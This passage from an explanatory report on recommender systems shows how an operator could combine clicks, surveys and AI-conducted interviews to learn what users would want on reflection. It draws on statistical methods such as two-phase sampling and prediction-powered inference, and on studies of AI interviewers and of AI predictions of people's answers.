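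The operator should keep both ratings. The first is roughly what a survey would have collected, and the second is Ruth's verdict, so the difference between them estimates how wrong the survey is about that video.

### Interviews conducted by AI

A thousand of these interviews would take 500 hours of interviewers' time, not counting preparation and missed appointments. AI can do most of that work. Austin and colleagues estimated that the computing for each interview cost less than a cent, while they paid each participant $3. But interviews still take up participants' time. The median participant took 14.5 minutes when the survey began with an AI interview, compared with under seven minutes when it had only fixed questions.

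Geiecke and Jaravel compared the quality of AI and human interviews on subjects such as housing, careers and climate change. The human interviewers were sociologists who had a PhD or were working towards one. Eight other sociology PhD students graded the transcripts without being told whether the interviewer was an AI or a human. They graded each transcript against two standards of comparison, using a scale on which 3 meant an average human expert and 5 the best.

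| Interviewer | Compared with experts using text chat | Compared with experts in person |
|---|---|---|
| AI, by voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Human, in person | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, by text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, by text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average is based on only 15 to 17 grades, with a standard error of about 0.3, so the top two rows are too close to rank. The AI was a version of GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. The results suggest that an operator should let people talk instead of making them type.

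A small randomised experiment, *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), provides similar evidence. It assigned 41 students to typed interviews with either a trained non-expert or a small open AI model, which could only ask follow-ups to questions the researchers had written. Interviews took about as long with either, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, though with so few students they could have missed a difference of up to 0.75 points on a five-point scale. On the first day, the AI repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages, so the researchers excluded its four interviews from that day and fixed the system.

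The largest test comes from recruitment. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an AI voice interviewer, a human interviewer, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. They offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, and applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally. Of those offered a choice, 78% picked the AI.

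Five percent of job applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and another seven percent had technical trouble. An app's users lack a job applicant's strong reason to carry on. In Austin and colleagues' experiment, only ten of 2,253 people dropped out, all before they reached the AI, but these were paid survey-takers. Job applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores than those who chose a person. An operator who lets users choose their interviewer will therefore get two different groups, and shouldn't attribute differences between their answers to the interviewer.

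In the study's 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel attribute much of the AI's advantage to consistency. Consistency would help a cascade too, because if one interviewer always asks about sources and another never does, their verdicts will differ for reasons unrelated to the users. But it also has a drawback, since a single AI interviewer would apply the same prejudices to everybody, while those of twenty human interviewers may partly cancel out.

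Some people also dislike being interviewed by an AI. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 15 of 66 participants missed human contact, 13 complained of repetitive questions and 9 found the interview superficial. The paper advises against relying on AI alone for sensitive subjects, or for detailed discussion of screenshots and similar material. Going through a week of someone's videos could involve both, so a sensible operator would have human interviewers conduct perhaps one interview in ten and compare the results with the AI's.

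### Predicting a person's other answers

So far, the operator has used the interview to collect Ruth's verdicts on particular videos. The operator could also use a language model to predict, from the transcript, what she would say about thousands of videos she never discussed.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this idea. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model different kinds of information about each person and asked it to predict that person's first set of answers. In the paper's current version,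 the model is Claude Opus 5.5, except in one row.

| What the prediction used | Share of answers it got right |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Both | 72.8% |
| Both, with a smaller model trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

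The last row is the benchmark, because a model can't be expected to reproduce answers that people don't reliably repeat themselves. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85% accuracy often quoted from an earlier version of the study was accuracy divided by people's own consistency. The equivalent now is 69.4/79.5, or 87%.

The row with the smaller model is the most encouraging for a cascade. That model got 69.0% right before training and 75.2% after training on other people's interviews and answers. When the researchers trained it with only facts such as age and gender, it got 62.2%. So training on other people's data helped mainly when the model also had a lot of information about the person in question.

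The results also support shorter interviews. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. However, the first 24 minutes of an interview might cover fewer subjects than a random fifth of a long conversation, which still touches on most of them.

However, interviews predicted no better than other survey answers, which are much easier to collect. Neither improved predictions in games where participants divided or risked real money. The test also measured ordinary survey answers rather than considered preferences.

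A smaller study, *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), found no benefit from interviews. An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten broad questions about their lives and character and following up on their answers. The participants also answered 25 moral dilemmas. A model given the full transcript predicted 40.0% of their answers, compared with 39.2% for the same model given no information about the person and 40.7% for guessing the majority answer. Among the 26 participants for whom the researchers could make the comparison, follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than four fixed ones.

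For 85% of the wrong predictions checked, the transcript contained nothing that would have pointed to the person's actual choice. The same transcripts did help the model guess people's personality types, so the interviews had collected real information about people, but it had little bearing on the decisions. In Park and colleagues' interviews, participants stated or implied the answers to about half of the survey questions, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

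The half-hour interview for Ruth's app should therefore be about videos. An account of her childhood might show that she is curious and careful with money, but not whether she wants to watch a lecture on Thursday night.

Short conversations about the task can work quite well. Li and colleagues tested a method called GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which a language model questions someone for up to five minutes and then predicts their decisions in new cases. They recruited 388 people for three tasks, including predicting which online articles a person would want to read. GATE beat a description users wrote themselves in six of ten comparisons. For articles, asking open-ended questions also worked better than having people label examples. Participants mostly found GATE no more tiring than writing a description.

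The study also shows why stated rules need to be checked against specific cases. One participant wrote that a valid email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Ruth's rule about no lectures after nine should be checked in the same way.

### Profiles that users can edit

The corrected summary at the end of Ruth's interview can become a profile that she can read and change later. Summarizing an interview seems to lose little, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7% when Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet points.

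In *Co-Authoring the Self*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested editable profiles on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. AI used each user's past ratings to write three short texts describing what they had enjoyed lately, what they liked in the long run, and what they disliked. Over eight weeks, 216 of 1,775 active users (12%) edited their profile at least once.

Users kept almost two thirds of the AI's sentences about their long-term likes, but deleted or completely rewrote more than half of those about their dislikes. One user deleted a sentence about films with strong female characters and wrote "Reality TV is garbage" instead. Another explained that they rated films after watching them with other people, so the ratings didn't reflect their own taste, a problem that more rating data would not have revealed.

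It is much less clear whether editing changed what people did. Users who edited their profiles also watched and re-rated more films, but editing was optional, and keen users are more likely to edit. The researchers adjusted for earlier activity but had no control group. They also write that editing went with more varied viewing, but their results show less varied viewing among people who edited once and no difference among those who edited more often. The edits never reached the recommender, so better recommendations can't explain any of these differences.

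An editable profile is a good way to store what an interview has found and let Ruth correct it when her life changes, but it can't replace the interview. If the app wrote that Ruth enjoys clear explanations of rising prices, she would leave the sentence alone, even though it also covers the gold-coin seller's explanations.

### Panels that deliberate for everyone

An operator could also bring small groups of users together. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) suggests that such groups could work intensively on how a recommender should serve people in the long run, and that the operator could apply their conclusions to all its users. The institute offers this as one option and reports no trial of it. It considers users' own settings the best evidence where they exist.

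For Ruth's app, sixty randomly chosen users might spend two weekends hearing from creators, economists and the app's engineers, and arguing with one another. They could discuss questions that are poorly suited to private interviews, such as how the feed affects people who don't use it, or how to treat new creators fairly. They might decide that a lecture by someone who sells what he recommends should carry a notice and rank lower.

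Applying such conclusions to individuals ignores the differences between them. Suppose that after two weekends, 65% of the panel want lectures before entertainment in the evening. If the panel is typical and the app does this for everyone, it will be wrong for 35% of users, perhaps including Ruth. Park and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost. The most common answer was right for 59.3% of people, while a prediction based on each person's own interview and survey was right for 72.8%. On Su and colleagues' dilemmas, though, the majority answer did as well as anything else, so following the majority loses little accuracy when the operator knows nothing more useful about the individual.

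The panel members also know why they chose the rule, because they heard the arguments, but Ruth just finds that her feed has changed. She might have agreed after two weekends of discussion, or she might have been one of the 35%.

A panel is therefore best used to set rules that have to be the same for everyone, leaving matters of taste to each user. For example, it could decide which facts every interviewee should get about a video, which the operator's staff would otherwise decide, while Ruth would decide whether she wants lectures on Thursday. If a panel does recommend something about taste, the app can make it a default that users can change, then interview a random sample of them to learn whether they would keep it.

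### Testing whether the interviewer steers the answer

The most serious objection to interviews is that the interviewer may influence the answers. Perhaps Ruth marked the short lecture down because an attentive stranger had brought up the gold coins and seemed to expect her to.

Interviews can change people's answers. Austin and colleagues told their AI not to ask leading questions, and it gave people no new facts. But those who talked to it before answering the fixed question about immigration were more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. Answers on tariffs did not shift in this way. Other participants answered first, then talked to the AI, and got the same question again later in the survey. On immigration, the share who changed their answer was 13 percentage points higher than among people with no follow-up, and on tariffs it was 8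 points higher. The changes tended slightly towards the extremes.

Asking a single written "why?" also raised the share who changed their answer, by 6 and 3 percentage points, though the second increase could be chance. So part of the effect seems to come from having to give reasons, which is part of deliberation. The experiment can't show how much of the rest was reflection rather than steering. Li and colleagues looked for a shift after their five-minute conversations and found none, but with only 20 to 30 people for each method and task, they would probably have missed a small one.

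A user's change of mind should come from the facts, so it is suspect if it depends on who presents them. The operator can check this by randomly assigning users to different interviewers, such as two AI models with differently worded instructions and a few people. The test needs a fair number of interviews. If about 70% of users choose the university lecture, 100 interviews per interviewer give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on the difference between any two interviewers, and 400 give about 6. Two AI models may share a prejudice in favour of universities, so it's worth including at least one human interviewer who is sceptical of them. The operator can also have someone mark each leading question in a sample of transcripts, using the definition from *SparkMe*.

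Some users should get a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the speaker's home town, instead of the one about gold coins. If their ratings fall nearly as far, they are reacting to the interviewer's interest in the speaker rather than to what they learned.

The next test is to reverse the order of the arguments. Half of the users hear first that the speaker sells gold coins and then that his explanation is unusually clear, and the other half hear the reverse. An AI interviewer makes this easy. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, notes that they can randomise the order of both questions and answer options. If 76% choose the university lecture in one order and 64% in the other, the operator can average the two groups and estimate 70%. But it should trust the individual verdicts less, because about one user in eight would have answered differently after hearing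 the arguments in the other order.

Austin and colleagues repeated their question within the same survey, so their results don't show how long the changes lasted. An operator should wait several weeks, then ask the question again in the app, with no interviewer present and no reminder of the earlier answer. Some people will change their minds anyway. In Park and colleagues' study, about one answer in five had changed after only two weeks, though no one had tried to influence it.

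The fair comparison is therefore between people who switched during the interview and people whose minds it didn't change. Suppose 80% of users who preferred the university lecture from the start still prefer it a month later. If 75% of those who switched to it during the interview do too, the interview's effect has mostly lasted. If only 45% do, most of the effect has worn off. A small gap is expected, since people who switch are often close to undecided.

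Ruth may also have forgotten about the gold coins. To check, the app can remind a random half of the users of the fact, without comment, before asking again. If the reminded users go back to their interview verdicts and the others don't, the verdicts were sound and the users had forgotten the fact. The app should then show the fact next to the video, where Ruth can see it before she clicks.

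## Linking the stages and dividing the budget

Once the interviews have passed these tests, the operator of Ruth's app has a few hundred verdicts it can trust, thousands of survey answers, and clicks from everybody. It might use them to estimate an average, such as the share of viewers who would stand by their top marks for sensational lectures. It might also use them to predict one person's judgment, such as whether Ruth would stand by hers, or to decide whether to escalate her case so that somebody asks her. More interviews will make the average as precise as the budget allows, but they won't do the same for a prediction about Ruth, who may differ from everyone interviewed so far.

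### How error builds up

Suppose the app's predictions from behaviour have a correlation of 0.6 with the answers to follow-up questions, those answers have a correlation of 0.7 with survey ratings, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with interview verdicts. If each stage adds its own error, unrelated to the errors at the other stages, the correlations multiply:

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34

Behaviour accounts for only 0.34², or about 11%, of the variation in verdicts, even though each link looks fairly strong on its own. If half of all videos deserve a good verdict and the app marks half of them as good, it will be right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

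The errors may well be related, though. Ruth both clicked on the short lecture and gave it five stars because she didn't know about the gold coins. Shared mistakes like this make clicks and ratings agree without bringing either closer to the verdict. Behaviour can also contain something the survey misses, in which case multiplying the correlations gives too low a figure. If clicks and ratings correlate at 0.6, and ratings and verdicts at 0.8, the product is 0.48, but the true correlation between clicks and verdicts could be anything from 0 to 0.96.

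The people the operator interviews also click on videos and answer surveys, so it can compare their clicks directly with the verdicts they give in interviews. The model that predicts verdicts should therefore use both behaviour and survey answers. If it used clicks only through their relationship to survey answers, it could lose useful information that the answers don't capture.

### The two-phase estimator

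To estimate an average, the operator can survey *N* people and interview a random *n* of them. It fits a straight line to the data from the interviewed people, with slope *b*, to predict verdicts from ratings. The estimate is then:

average verdict of the *n* + *b* × (average rating of all *N* − average rating of the *n*)

Suppose 48% of the interviewed people stand by their choice. They happened to give an average rating of 4.2 stars, compared with 4.0 for everyone surveyed. If each extra star raises the chance that someone stands by their choice by 10 percentage points, the 0.2-star difference accounts for two points, so the operator lowers its estimate to 46%.

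To see how precise this is, write *s*² for the variance of the verdicts and *r* for the correlation between ratings and verdicts. The ratings predict a part of each verdict, with variance *r*²*s*², and leave a remainder with variance (1 − *r*²)*s*². The operator learns about the predictable part from all *N* people but about the remainder only from the *n* it interviewed, so:

variance ≈ *s*²(1 − *r*²)/*n* + *s*²*r*²/*N*

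At the best mix, moving a dollar from surveys to interviews makes no difference. One more interview lowers the variance by about *s*²(1 − *r*²)/*n*², and one more survey lowers it by about *s*²*r*²/*N*². Dividing each by its cost and setting the two equal gives:

*n*/*N* = √[((1 − *r*²)/*r*²) × (cost of a survey/cost of an interview)]

The results below are for a budget of $10,000, with surveys at $0.50 each and interviews at $50 each. The margins of error are for a share close to 50%.

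| Correlation between ratings and verdicts | Interviews | Surveys | Margin of error | Precision compared with interviews alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews alone | 200 | 0 | ±6.9 points | 1 |
| 0.5 | 189 | 1,092 | ±6.3 points | 1.2 times |
| 0.7 | 182 | 1,785 | ±5.4 points | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 166 | 3,423 | ±3.6 points | 3.6 times |

Precision here is one divided by the variance. With a correlation of 0.9, the operator gets the same precision as 723 interviews alone, which would cost about $36,000. Interviews still take up most of the budget in every row, including 83% in the last. A very good survey lets the operator drop only 34 interviews, and the gain comes from the information the surveys add to the remaining 166.

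The operator won't know the correlation in advance, but if it plans for 0.9 and the actual correlation is 0.5, it still does slightly better than with interviews alone. At these prices, surveys aren't worth their cost if the correlation is below about 0.2. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a similar limit for AI judges checked against human labels, which accounts for the cost of running the judge.

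Behavioural data costs almost nothing extra, so the second term in the variance is close to zero. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a rule of thumb that free predictions cut the number of expensive answers needed by a fraction *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the predictions and the answers. Behaviour with a correlation of 0.34 would save the operator about 11% of its interviews, and saving half would require a correlation of about 0.71.

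The same reasoning extends to more stages. With the correlations at the start of this section, surveys and interviews together are 2.16 times as precise as interviews alone. Adding behaviour and follow-up questions raises this only to 2.25, if a follow-up question costs 2 cents and the same $10,000 is divided in the best way. These cheaper stages therefore add little when estimating an average, and they are included mainly because the app has to rank videos for people who have never answered a survey.

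Operators may also spend too little on the expensive stage. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) used a cheap AI model to grade the output of other AI systems and corrected its grades with a model that cost about 16 times as much. The expensive model graded 5% of the cases, but the best share under the square-root rule was about 17%. The 5% design still ranked the systems correctly 94% of the time. The paper also shows that if one set of expensive labels can correct the grades of several systems, the best ratio of expensive to cheap labels rises with the square root of the number of systems. If an operator can use the same interviews to interpret surveys about 25 kinds of video, the best ratio of interviews to surveys on any one kind is therefore five times what it would be if the interviews served only that kind. This holds only if a five-star rating means the same thing for all 25.

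### Prediction-powered inference

*Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020) traces two-phase sampling to a 1938 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) comes to the same idea from machine learning. Its method takes a model's average prediction for a large group, measures the model's average error on a small group with known answers, and subtracts that error. If the model predicts that 62% of all viewers would stand by their choice, and it overestimates by 16 points among the people interviewed, the corrected estimate is 46%.

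The method is attractive because it works with any model, including a neural network that nobody understands. A bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the predictions by a factor that depends on how useful they are, so that poor predictions have little effect on the estimate. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians had published both formulas decades earlier. *PPI++* is the two-phase estimator above, with the factor in place of the slope *b*.

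Mozer also identifies pooling interviews across groups as an easy mistake to make when comparing those groups. Suppose a model predicts that 75% of viewers would stand by a sensational lecture and 65% by a university one. Interviews show that the model overestimates by 40 points for sensational lectures and is right on average for university ones. An operator who pools equal numbers of interviews about each kind will find an average error of 20 points.

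| | Predicted | After one shared correction | After separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational lectures | 75% | 55% | 35% |
| University lectures | 65% | 45% | 65% |

The shared correction doesn't change the difference between the two kinds of lecture, so the sensational ones still rank higher. More interviews won't help, because the pooled error would still be 20 points. The operator has to correct each kind of lecture separately.

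Separate corrections use up interviews quickly. If the operator divides 189 interviews among 20 kinds of video, it has about nine for each, and it must use those nine both to estimate the average and to judge how far to trust the predictions. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, work out when this backfires. For normally distributed data and a very large number of predictions, *PPI++* beats the expensive answers alone only if the correlation is above:

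1/√(*n* − 2)

The threshold correlation is 0.07 with 189 interviews, which almost any survey would pass. It rises to 0.38 with nine interviews, so an operator whose click data has a correlation of 0.34 would do better to ignore the clicks. Partial pooling is a sensible compromise, in which the operator starts from the shared correction and adjusts it for each kind of video only as far as the interviews about that kind justify.

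Another mistake is using the same interviews to train the model and to measure its errors. The model has been trained on those verdicts, so its errors on them will look too small. The method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) avoids this and still uses every interview for both purposes. The operator can split the interviews into five parts, train on four, measure the errors on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used to measure errors once. Zrnic and Candès found that this gave more precise results than permanently setting some interviews aside for training.

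All of these methods assume that the operator chose the interviewed people at random, or knows how likely each person was to be included. They correct the model's errors but not response bias.

### A cascade in daily use

*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses a two-stage system of this kind to estimate the share of views that go to a given category, such as recipes or AI-generated images. A fast model gives every item a score from 0 to 1. A slower, more accurate language model labels around a million items a day. The system sorts the scores into bands and uses the labels to estimate what share of the items in each band belong to the category.

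To measure an experiment, Pinterest then only has to count how many views fall into each band. If 90% of views are in a band where 1% of items belong to the category, and 10% are in a band where 30% do, the estimate is 0.9% + 3% = 3.9%. The system covers about 100 experiments a day. It also covers more than 20 times as many experimental groups as labelling each group separately would on the same budget.

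Across about 300 checks, the system's 95% confidence interval contained the language model's own estimate 92% of the time. That is about as good as can be expected, since the language model's estimate also contains sampling error. The cheap scores were less accurate at measuring the size of a large change. When Pinterest filtered out items from one category, the category's share of views fell by 0.70 percentage points according to the language model and by 1.03 according to the cheap scores. The filter used those same scores to choose which items to remove, which may explain the overestimate.

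Xu and colleagues treat the language model's labels as the truth and note that the cheap scores inherit any mistakes in the labels. Comparing the two stages can't reveal these mistakes. Similarly, if all the interviewers for Ruth's app were biased towards universities, the operator would correct its surveys to match the interviews, and every later check would pass.

The system also uses one set of corrections for all of Pinterest. This works across countries, but Xu and colleagues warn that it may fail across subjects, because an item about art may be more likely to be AI-generated than an item about home decoration with the same score. This is the same problem as Mozer's, and it arises even though Pinterest has far more labels than Ruth's app will have interviews.

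### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

An operator may also want to know whether a change to the ranking improves an outcome that takes months to measure. Large platforms usually test changes with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. They judge these tests by proxies that are quicker to measure, and *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) shows how to learn a good proxy.

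They start from a collection of old A/B tests in which the platform measured both the proxies and the long-run outcome. A good proxy should move in the same direction as the long-run outcome, and it should move enough to be visible above the noise. They combine these in a single measure:

quality = *ρ*/√(1 + noise)

Here *ρ* is the correlation, across experiments, between a change's true effect on the proxy and its true effect on the long-run outcome. *Noise* is the variance of the random error in measuring the proxy, divided by the variance of its true effects. Noise falls as the experiment gets larger, so the best proxy depends on the number of users. Suppose Ruth's app could use either a survey-based score, which tracks the long-run outcome well but is noisy, or viewing time, which tracks it poorly but has little noise.

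| Proxy | *ρ* | Noise, small test | Quality, small test | Noise, test ten times as large | Quality, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey score | 0.8 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Viewing time | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Viewing time is slightly better in the small test, but the survey score is much better in the large one. The method can also combine several proxies, giving less weight to two that provide mostly the same information.

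Tripuraneni and colleagues tried this on 307 A/B tests of a large recommender, most with between 1 million and 100 million users. On tests held out from the fitting, their combination of three proxies had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method of combining the three and 0.258 for the best single proxy. Their combination was still only weakly linked to the long-run outcome, even on a platform with so much data.

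The researchers also had to remove agreement between the proxies and the long-run outcome that was due to chance. If an experimental group happens to contain unusually keen users, both will look good even if the change did nothing. In their data, the random errors in many proxies had a correlation of around 0.6 with those in the long-run outcome. An operator who only compared past results would therefore overestimate how good its proxies are.

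For a cascade, the long-run outcome could be the average interview verdict in each group. Few operators could afford enough interviews in enough experiments, so most would have to use predicted verdicts, corrected with occasional interviews. Retention is much easier to measure in every test, but it is not the same as what users would want on reflection.

### The 2018 experiment on slow judgments

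Predicting one person's verdict is much harder than estimating the average verdict. If ratings and verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, knowing the person's rating reduces the typical error by only 13%. Further interviews with other people can't improve on that unless they reveal something else that predicts verdicts.

The most direct test of the idea is *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), a joint project of the University of Oxford and the research organisation Ought. In one of its motivating examples, which is close to Ruth's case, a student gets video lectures that other people clicked on and liked, but would prefer lectures that someone had judged after tracking down the sources. Each such judgment might take hours, so the researchers proposed collecting many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and training a model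 on both to predict the slow ones.

The dataset contains about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, mostly volunteers who wanted to practise estimating probabilities. In one task, people judged numerical comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, and could search the web. For each question, they gave a probability, which they could revise twice.

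| | Numerical comparisons | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fast answer | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Medium answer | 60 more seconds | 90 more seconds |
| Slow answer | 180 more seconds | 360 more seconds |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |

The researchers hid many of the slow answers from the models during training, to imitate an operator who can collect only a few. They trained each model with all the slow answers in the training data, with 10% of them ("light" masking) and with 3% ("heavy" masking). They then tested how well the models predicted slow answers in a separate test set. The figures below are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

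| Method | Politics, all | Politics, 10% | Politics, 3% | Numbers, all | Numbers, 10% | Numbers, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Answers of similar users (nearest neighbours) | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| Hidden factors shared by users and questions (SVD) | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
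| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Neural network, steady change over time | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| Told the truth, predicts full confidence in it | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Told the truth, predicts the usual answer | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

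With only 3% of the slow answers, the regression kept much of its improvement over guessing 50%: about 70% on politics and 60% on numbers. This is encouraging, but the improvement was small to begin with. On politics, the best method reduced the error by only 10%, and its predictions were still typically off by about 35 percentage points.

The last two rows come from imaginary models that have access to the correct answers. Predicting that everybody would be fully confident of the truth was much worse than always predicting 50%, because people are often wrong or unsure. A model that checks facts well is therefore not necessarily a good model of Ruth.

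The regression used only other judgments of the same question, not who was answering or what the question was about, yet it did about as well as any other method. The neural networks, which were meant to learn about both users and questions, did barely better than guessing 50%.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of the method, for three reasons:

- Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but less so than the researchers had hoped, which left little for a model to learn about the difference.
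- They couldn't tell real differences between people from noise. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the best two thirds may not have differed in accuracy at all.
- Questions varied a lot in difficulty, but there were too few of them for the models of the time to learn which ones would be hard.

Another limitation of the design is that the models usually had to predict a person's slow answer without access to their fast one. For cases in the test set, the researchers always hid the same person's medium answer and hid the fast answer 80% of the time. Ruth's app would normally have her click and perhaps her rating, so its task would be easier, but the table doesn't show by how much.

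The experiment therefore leaves open whether a few deep reviews can stand in for many, as Forethought hopes. For anyone who tries again, it is still good advice to follow the researchers' recommendations, which were to use tasks that reward more research, collect more answers from each person, include practice questions, and ask for replies that give more information than a probability. They also suggested asking about matters of taste as well as fact. They had tried this by asking researchers to rate the usefulness of machine learning papers, but too few volunteers took part. The half-hour interview about Ruth's week would follow most of these recommendations, since she rates several videos before and after learning something about them and explains each change.

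### What language models have added

Language models largely remove the 2018 project's problem with questions, because they can read a political statement or a lecture transcript without having to learn the language from a few thousand examples. The imaginary models give some idea of how much this could help, since using whether each political statement was true, and how people usually answer true and false ones, would have cut the error from 0.123 to 0.112.

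Models have been less successful at standing in for people. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes treating human answers as the standard and a model's predictions of them as extra evidence, which applies prediction-powered inference to experiments on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports the gains from this in practice. Adding 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 more human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another project used 100 human answers from each of two large social surveys, and the gain was up to 14%.

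Gains of that size are roughly what the two-phase formula gives for a correlation of 0.35. Hullman and colleagues attribute their size partly to the models' errors and partly to the statistical methods, which are still improving. They also point out that people are hard to predict because they may hold inconsistent views and answer the same question differently on another day. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models may do better, but they can't predict the part of an answer that changes from day to day.

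Predictions of whole experiments look better. Hullman and colleagues cite two large comparisons in which the effects that models predicted correlated with the effects found in people at roughly 0.5 and 0.85. But the models exaggerated the effects, and in one comparison they produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. An operator who used simulated users to choose between rankings would therefore see many improvements that don't exist. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) still calls language models "fragile" for describing what people think.

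Park and his co-authors found that a person's own interview and survey answers help a model much more than facts such as age and gender. In a cascade, a language model is therefore most useful for reading what users have written and watched, and for extending their verdicts to similar videos. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, recommends collecting at least some real answers and using simulated people to amplify them.

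### When to escalate

If the aim is still to estimate an average, the operator can do better than giving everyone the same chance of an interview. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) proves that the chance of getting an expensive answer in each case should be proportional to the typical size of the cheap answer's error. Above a certain level of uncertainty, the operator should always pay for the expensive answer.

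For a yes-or-no verdict that the model predicts with probability *p*, the typical error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). If the operator interviews 10% of the people whose verdicts are a toss-up, it should therefore interview 6% of those with a 90% chance of standing by their choice and 2% of those with a 99% chance. To calculate the average correction, it must weight each person by the inverse of their chance of being interviewed, as with uneven survey samples, so someone from the 2% group counts as 50 people.

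In one test, the researchers estimated how often a large AI model would prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. They combined its judgments with those of a cheaper, small model trained to predict its choices. This reached a given accuracy with about 40% of the budget that the large model alone would have needed. Much of the saving came simply from combining the two models. Using uncertainty to choose which cases the large model judged added little on some datasets, either because the cases were about equally hard or because the small model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes.

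A decision about what to show Ruth also depends on the stakes. A simple rule is to escalate if:

stakes × (chance of error now − chance of error after asking) > cost of asking

The stakes are the harm a wrong decision would do to everyone it affects, and the burden of asking includes the user's time. The values in these examples are invented.

| Decision | Stakes | Chance of error now | Chance of error after asking | Expected saving | Cost | Ask? |
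|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show Ruth this lecture tonight? | $2 | 40% | 25%, with a survey | $0.30 | $0.50 | No |
| Show Ruth lectures after nine for the next year? | $100 | 40% | 20%, with a survey | $20 | $0.50 | Yes |
| The same, once she has answered the survey | $100 | 20% | 10%, with an interview | $10 | $50 | No |
| Rank sensational lectures lower for 10,000 users? | $100,000 | 30% | 10%, with 40 interviews | $20,000 | $2,000 | Yes |

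An interview is worthwhile when the answer will shape many later decisions, either for one person or for a large group, but almost never for a single video, even if the app's estimate for that video is very uncertain. The third row also shows why the operator should apply the rule again after each stage. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) makes the same point about human checks on AI reports, which are valuable only for what they add to the report.

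The rule needs calibrated probabilities. Of the cases the model gives a 90% chance of a good verdict, about 90% should get one, and the operator can check this against its interviews. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page about the 2018 project, describes calibration as a central aim, including in unfamiliar situations, so that a system can recognise them and ask a person for guidance.

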